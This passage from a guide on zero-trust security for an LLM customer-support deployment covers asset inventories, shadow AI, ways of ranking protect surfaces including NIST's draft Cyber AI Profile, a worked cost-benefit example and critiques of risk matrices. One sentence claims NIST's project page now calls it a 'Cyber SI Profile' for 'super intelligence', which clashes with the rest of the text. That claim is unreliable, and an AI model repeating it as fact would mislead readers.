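Kulkarni and Roza advise organisations to document all their protect surfaces, and the risk and importance of each, before choosing which to work on. They suggest searching for one category of data at a time, because looking for everything at once takes a huge effort. Software can find loose files such as documents and spreadsheets. Fewer tools can find data in databases, so the team may have to interview the people who run those databases.

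An inventory of an LLM system also has to cover what the model can do. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a May working session on AI agents and zero trust, proposes listing every tool, plugin, API and outside service an agent can reach, and the actions each allows. For software packages, Kulkarni and Roza recommend a software bill of materials, which lists an application's components with their suppliers and versions. A company with such a list could have found within minutes every machine that had the malicious LiteLLM release.

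An entry for the appliance company's gateway might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who looks after it? | Two named engineers |
| What is it for? | Relaying model requests from the application server and the ingestion job |
| Which credentials does it hold? | The key to the model provider |
| What passes through it? | System prompts, customers' questions, order records, passages from manuals |
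| Who can connect to it? | The two programs above, and administrators from a separate network |
| Can a stranger reach it from the internet? | No; an engineer tested this on 2 November |

The last answer includes a date because it could change without anyone noticing.

Some entries will have no answer to the second question. Suppose the team finds an unnamed program that logs in to the vector database every Sunday. It could be left over from an old test, or it could be deleting expired returns policies. Kulkarni and Roza advise against switching off such components. If this one is deleting expired policies, switching it off could bring them back into customers' answers.

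The advice shouldn't stop a team from containing an obvious danger. If the unnamed program accepts connections from the internet without a login, the team can block outside connections and record what the program does while investigating. If there are signs that an intruder installed it, the team should isolate the machine immediately, even if this causes some disruption.

### AI tools that staff use without approval

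Employees sometimes use AI tools that the security team has never heard of, a practice known as shadow AI. Free tools won't be in the company's purchasing records, and each tool leaves different traces.

| Unapproved use | What it puts at risk | Where a team could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A support agent pastes complaints into a personal chatbot account | Customers' personal details | Records of outgoing connections |
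| A sales manager connects an AI note-taker to a work mailbox | Everything the note-taker's token can read | The email service's list of connected applications |
| A developer runs a test gateway on a rented machine | A provider key, and perhaps the cloud account | Cloud bills, scans of the company's public addresses |
| A department buys its own document assistant | The documents that staff upload | Expense claims |

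Someone who uses a personal phone on a mobile network leaves none of these traces, so the team also has to ask people what they use. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if they don't expect punishment. If the company bans these tools without approving an alternative, staff could keep using them on devices it can't see.

The team should rank these tools by what they can access. The note-taker poses the same kind of risk as Salesloft's Drift, and a developer's test gateway could be as dangerous as LiteLLM's experimental Agent Platform.

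The purpose of an unapproved tool is usually clear once the team finds it, so there is less reason to wait. The team can revoke the note-taker's access that day and offer the sales manager an approved alternative.

### How good is the inventory?

Kulkarni and Roza reproduce a five-level maturity scale from NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee. The table lists the scale's levels for defining protect surfaces, with an example of each.

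| Level | How the organisation finds and classifies its DAAS elements | What this could look like at the appliance company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | By hand or not at all; data classification is missing or incomplete | An engineer keeps a list of the nine parts from memory |
| 2. Repeatable | Automated tools are in use, but without a standard way of using them | Two teams scan their own machines and keep separate lists |
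| 3. Defined | Staff have training and set processes for classifying data; discovery is becoming automatic | Every new store of data gets a label and an owner |
| 4. Managed | Tools immediately find new or changed elements and assign them to the right surface | A new index appears in the inventory as soon as somebody creates it |
| 5. Optimized | Discovery and classification are fully automatic | Nobody has to update the list by hand |

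The scale mostly measures automation, not completeness. An engineer could correctly list nine components by hand, while an automatic scanner could miss the system prompts because they look like ordinary text in a database. For a deployment this small, the third level is probably good enough if somebody checks the list whenever the system changes. A company with hundreds of AI applications would need more automation, because a handmade list would be out of date before anyone finished it.

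### Rules for choosing what comes first

Once the list is complete, Kulkarni and Roza propose ranking the surfaces by risk, importance to the organisation and current security maturity. Including maturity keeps a team from spending all its effort on systems that are important but already well protected. They give no formula for combining the three, so two teams with the same list could rank it differently.

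Kindervag would start with lower-value systems for practice, then move on to the most valuable ones, the "crown jewels". Kulkarni and Roza include his learning-curve chart, which puts the remaining, less important systems last. They add that working on one surface at a time lets a team apply the lessons from each to the next.

The technology services company WWT recommends securing critical assets first, starting with the "minimum viable business", meaning the systems a company would need to keep operating after a disaster. WWT sells zero trust services, and Kindervag works for a company that sells zero trust products. Neither gives evidence that one order works better than another.

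MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has a more detailed method called Crown Jewels Analysis. It starts with what the organisation is trying to achieve and works backwards:

1. The team lists the organisation's main objectives, such as delivering appliances that customers have bought.
2. It lists the tasks that each objective requires.
3. It identifies the information that each task needs.
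4. It identifies the machines and software that supply that information.

For each link, people who know the work judge whether the upper item would fail, work less well, need a workaround or carry on as normal if the lower item failed. An item is a crown jewel if its failure would stop an important objective.

NIST's draft guidance assigns priorities to security outcomes rather than to parts of a system. Here is how each rule might apply to the support assistant.

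| Rule | What the appliance company would probably do first | What the rule could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and Roza: risk, importance and maturity | Secure the gateway and the credential store, which other parts depend on and which are newer than the customer database | A cheap fix on a less important part |
| Kindervag: practise first | Lock down the vector database of public help pages, which only two programs need to reach | Attacks on valuable parts during the practice |
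| MITRE: work back from the mission | Protect the customer database, since deliveries stop without it | The gateway, because staff can answer questions by phone if the assistant fails |
| NIST's draft: priorities for outcomes | Give every program its own identity and list what depends on the AI system | Which component to start with |

MITRE's method would rank the gateway higher if the company included keeping customers' information private in its objectives. Without that objective, the method mainly identifies parts whose failure would stop work, and a thief can copy every order record without interrupting the company's work.

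### Why NIST may drop its priorities

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, applies the agency's general security framework to AI. The framework has 106 outcomes, such as managing identities and credentials. The draft gives each outcome a priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational") from each of three angles.

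| Outcome | Securing AI systems | Using AI for defence | Resisting attacks that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation understands its mission | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It understands which services it depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It states how much risk it will accept | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It manages identities and credentials | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Understanding the mission, where MITRE's method begins, has a priority of 3, the lowest level, in all three columns. Megas and colleagues say a 3 doesn't mean low priority, and they found standard security practices were enough for this outcome. They also call setting priorities "a subjective exercise".

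The draft received more than 1,400 comments, and many people found the priorities unclear. By April 2026 NIST preferred to remove them. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for that month's working session gives several reasons:

- A hospital and a shop have different priorities, and some organisations would need to combine the profile with another that ranks outcomes differently.
- AI changes quickly, so today's priorities could soon be out of date.
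- Readers could confuse importance with urgency.
- A low ranking could make it harder for a team to get money for something its own organisation considers critical.

The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) show how much the choice of scale matters. In the draft, managing identities has the highest priority for securing AI systems, but it is rated "minimal" on an alternative scale that measures how much AI changes the task. Both ratings make sense, since a task can be essential even if AI doesn't change it.

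NIST had planned to publish a fuller draft of the profile in 2026. As of mid-November, the December 2025 version was still the only draft on the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, and the project's status was "Reviewing Comments". The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

A team can still use the draft as a checklist, but it shouldn't treat the numbers as NIST's settled view. The reasons for removing them also support ranking the work based on the company's own systems and costs.

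### A worked ranking

Suppose the appliance company is considering three jobs. The amounts are fictional and in thousands of dollars.

- User-level rights for the prompt interface would limit each order lookup to the logged-in customer's orders. Attackers would manipulate the model just as often, but they would get much less from it.
- Locking down the vector database would allow connections only from the application server and the ingestion job. A takeover would do as much damage as before but would be less likely.
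- Separate gateway identities would stop an intruder in the gateway from using a shared credential to open the company's other stores.

For each job, the team estimates p, the chance that an attacker compromises the component in a year, and B, the average loss if that happens. The yearly saving is the fall in p × B, and the team divides it by the cost:

ratio = (p₀B₀ − p₁B₁) / cost

The 0 marks the values before the job and the 1 marks those after it.

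| Job | p × B before | p × B after | Yearly saving | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-level rights for the prompt interface | 0.9 × 690 = 621 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 585 | 120 | 4.9 |
| Locking down the vector database | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Separate gateway identities | 0.1 × 2,230 = 223 | 0.1 × 435 = 43.5 | 179.5 | 60 | 3.0 |

The prompt interface ranks first by both total risk (p × B before any work) and savings per dollar spent. The gateway has a much higher total risk than the vector database, 223 against 50, but the database ranks above it on savings because the database job saves $4 for every dollar spent and the gateway job saves $3.

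The order depends heavily on guesses. If the gateway's yearly chance of compromise is 20% instead of 10%, separate identities save 359 and the ratio rises to 6.0, which puts the gateway first. It overtakes the database at about 13% and the prompt interface at about 16%. Few teams could tell a 10% chance from a 16% one, so the gateway and the prompt interface are too close to rank. Checking whether the gateway is reachable from the internet would be more useful than debating the percentages.

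The table also understates the benefit of the gateway job. The ingestion job uses the same shared credential, so separate identities would also reduce the damage from a takeover there. If that takeover has a 5% chance each year and its average cost falls by 1,500, the company saves another 75 a year on average. The gateway job's ratio then rises from 3.0 to 4.2, just above the database's. A team should therefore count a control's effect on every component it protects.

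A ranking also can't include a job nobody has thought of. For example, a spending limit at the provider might cut the loss from compromised gateway provider keys from 200 to 50 and cost 1 in staff time. The yearly saving would be 0.1 × 150 = 15, giving a ratio of 15, which is higher than that of any of the three jobs in the table. Teams should look for small fixes like this before they debate the order of the large ones.

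Working down the list by ratio can also waste part of a fixed budget. With 180 to spend, the company would choose the prompt interface and the database, which together cost 130 and save 625 a year. The remaining 50 isn't enough for the gateway. The prompt interface and the gateway together cost exactly 180 and save 764.5 a year, so the company should choose them and find another 10 for the database later.

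### Are risk scores any better than guesses?

Many teams avoid estimates like these by using a risk matrix. They score likelihood and harm on short scales, such as 1 to 3, and multiply the scores. The risk analyst Tony Cox criticised this method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

One problem is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. A harm score of 2 is worse than a 1 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of two scores has no clear meaning. Each score also covers a wide range. For example, a likelihood score of 1 might cover any chance below one third and a 2 any chance from one third to two thirds, while a harm score of 2 might cover any loss from 1,000 to 2,000.

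| Component | Chance | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 1,990 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 637 |
| B | 0.35 | 1,010 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 354 |

Component B gets twice the score of A but has little more than half its expected loss. Cox showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and clearly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. He also showed that they can do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. LLM systems may well follow that pattern, with constant prompt injection attempts and rare takeovers of the credential store.

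A matrix also leaves out how much a fix costs and how well the fix works. Even a perfect matrix would rank the gateway above the vector database in the worked example, because it would measure only total risk.

Defenders of the matrix reply that rough rankings are useful when data are scarce. A team with no record of past attacks has no basis for choosing between a 5% and an 8% chance, but it can say that one event is likely and another is not. A matrix is also quick to fill in, and discussing the ratings may reveal that two people have very different ideas about what a component does. Cox himself recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

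Both methods are useful. A team can use rough categories to separate urgent jobs from trivial ones. For jobs that seem close in priority, it can use ranges, as it did for the blast radius, and see whether the order changes. This lets the team consider costs without treating the estimates as precise.

Kindervag rejects probability calculations altogether. He argues that attacks are imminent because attackers can always reach targets through the internet and already have the skills to attack them. He compares security to covering electrical outlets, which parents do without calculating the chance that a child will get a shock.

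The comparison works for cheap protection against serious harm. An outlet cover costs so little that its ratio would be high even if shocks were very rare, and the same is true of requiring a login on a gateway. The comparison is less helpful when a company can do only one of two jobs this year, and one costs $60,000 and the other $120,000.

### Practise first, or start with the greatest danger?

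Kindervag's advice to practise is sound because a mistake in a new access rule can cut the application server off from the customer database and stop the assistant from answering anyone. The same mistake on a test system affects only the people testing it. A team that breaks something important on its first attempt may also lose managers' support, which Kindervag considers essential to a zero trust programme.

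But practice takes time, and he also warns that threats now "move at machine speed". Megas and colleagues say the speed and scale of attacks using AI make it harder to put defences in place within the usual time. Exploits for AI software reached Amazon's decoys after a median of 107 minutes.

A team can use the worked example to make a rough estimate of the cost of delay. Suppose one team does the jobs in turn and each $10,000 of cost takes a week. The vector database then takes one week, the gateway six and the prompt interface 12.

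| Plan | Extra expected loss, compared with ranking by ratio |
|---|---|
| Lock down the vector database first, as practice | About $2,000 |
| Spend 12 weeks practising on a system of little value | About $186,000 |

Starting with the database secures it 12 weeks earlier, which saves about $9,000, but delays the prompt interface by a week, which costs about $11,000. The longer practice period delays all three jobs by almost three months. That delay might still be worthwhile if the practice prevented a very expensive mistake, but the team would need a good reason to expect one.

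The best protect surface to practice on is a small part of the real system that needs protection anyway. The vector database is a good choice because few programs connect to it and the team can rebuild it from the source documents.

If a component is open to the internet without a login, uses a default key or has a published credential, the team should fix it the same day, without waiting for practice or a ranking. The team has more time to fix a component that only two internal programs can reach, though an intruder already inside the network could still attack it.

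### When to rank again

Megas and colleagues recommend frequent reviews of how much AI risk an organisation will accept, because both threats and defences keep changing. NIST's May essay also suggests periodic reviews of agents' identities, permissions and tools. Scheduled reviews aren't enough, though, because a single change to the system can reverse the order of priority between them. The table shows how some changes would affect the original ranking.

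| Change | Revised estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New data source: the ingestion job adds internal files to the vector database | The loss from a database takeover rises from 1,000 to 5,000 | The database's ratio rises from 4.0 to 20, which puts it first |
| New model that resists prompt injection better | The prompt interface's yearly chance of compromise falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | Its ratio falls from 4.9 to 3.3, below the database |
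| New tool: the assistant can issue refunds | The loss at the prompt interface rises by 300, with or without user-level rights | Its ratio stays at 4.9, but the yearly loss that remains after the job rises from 36 to 306 |

The refund tool doesn't change the order of the existing jobs, but it increases the remaining loss, so a new job belongs on the list, such as requiring a person to approve refunds above a certain amount. A team that looked only at the ratios might miss this change.

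A new model can also increase risk. It might resist injection better but also be better at combining tools, so the team should test it with the company's own tools before lowering any risk estimate. If the model comes from a different provider, the company has a new supplier to assess and a new key to protect.

The team should also redo the ranking when an existing credential gains a new permission, when the company takes on a new supplier or a current one has an incident, and when news emerges that criminals are exploiting a flaw in software the company uses. It should do the same after finishing a job, because that reduces the benefit of related controls. For example, once every program has its own identity, blocking the gateway's connections to the internal stores brings less benefit than before.

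For each change, the team can update the inventory entry, trace the affected connections and recalculate the jobs that depend on them, without repeating the whole exercise. The easiest way to ensure this happens is to require it before a new tool, data source or model goes live, when the person making the change still remembers what it can reach.
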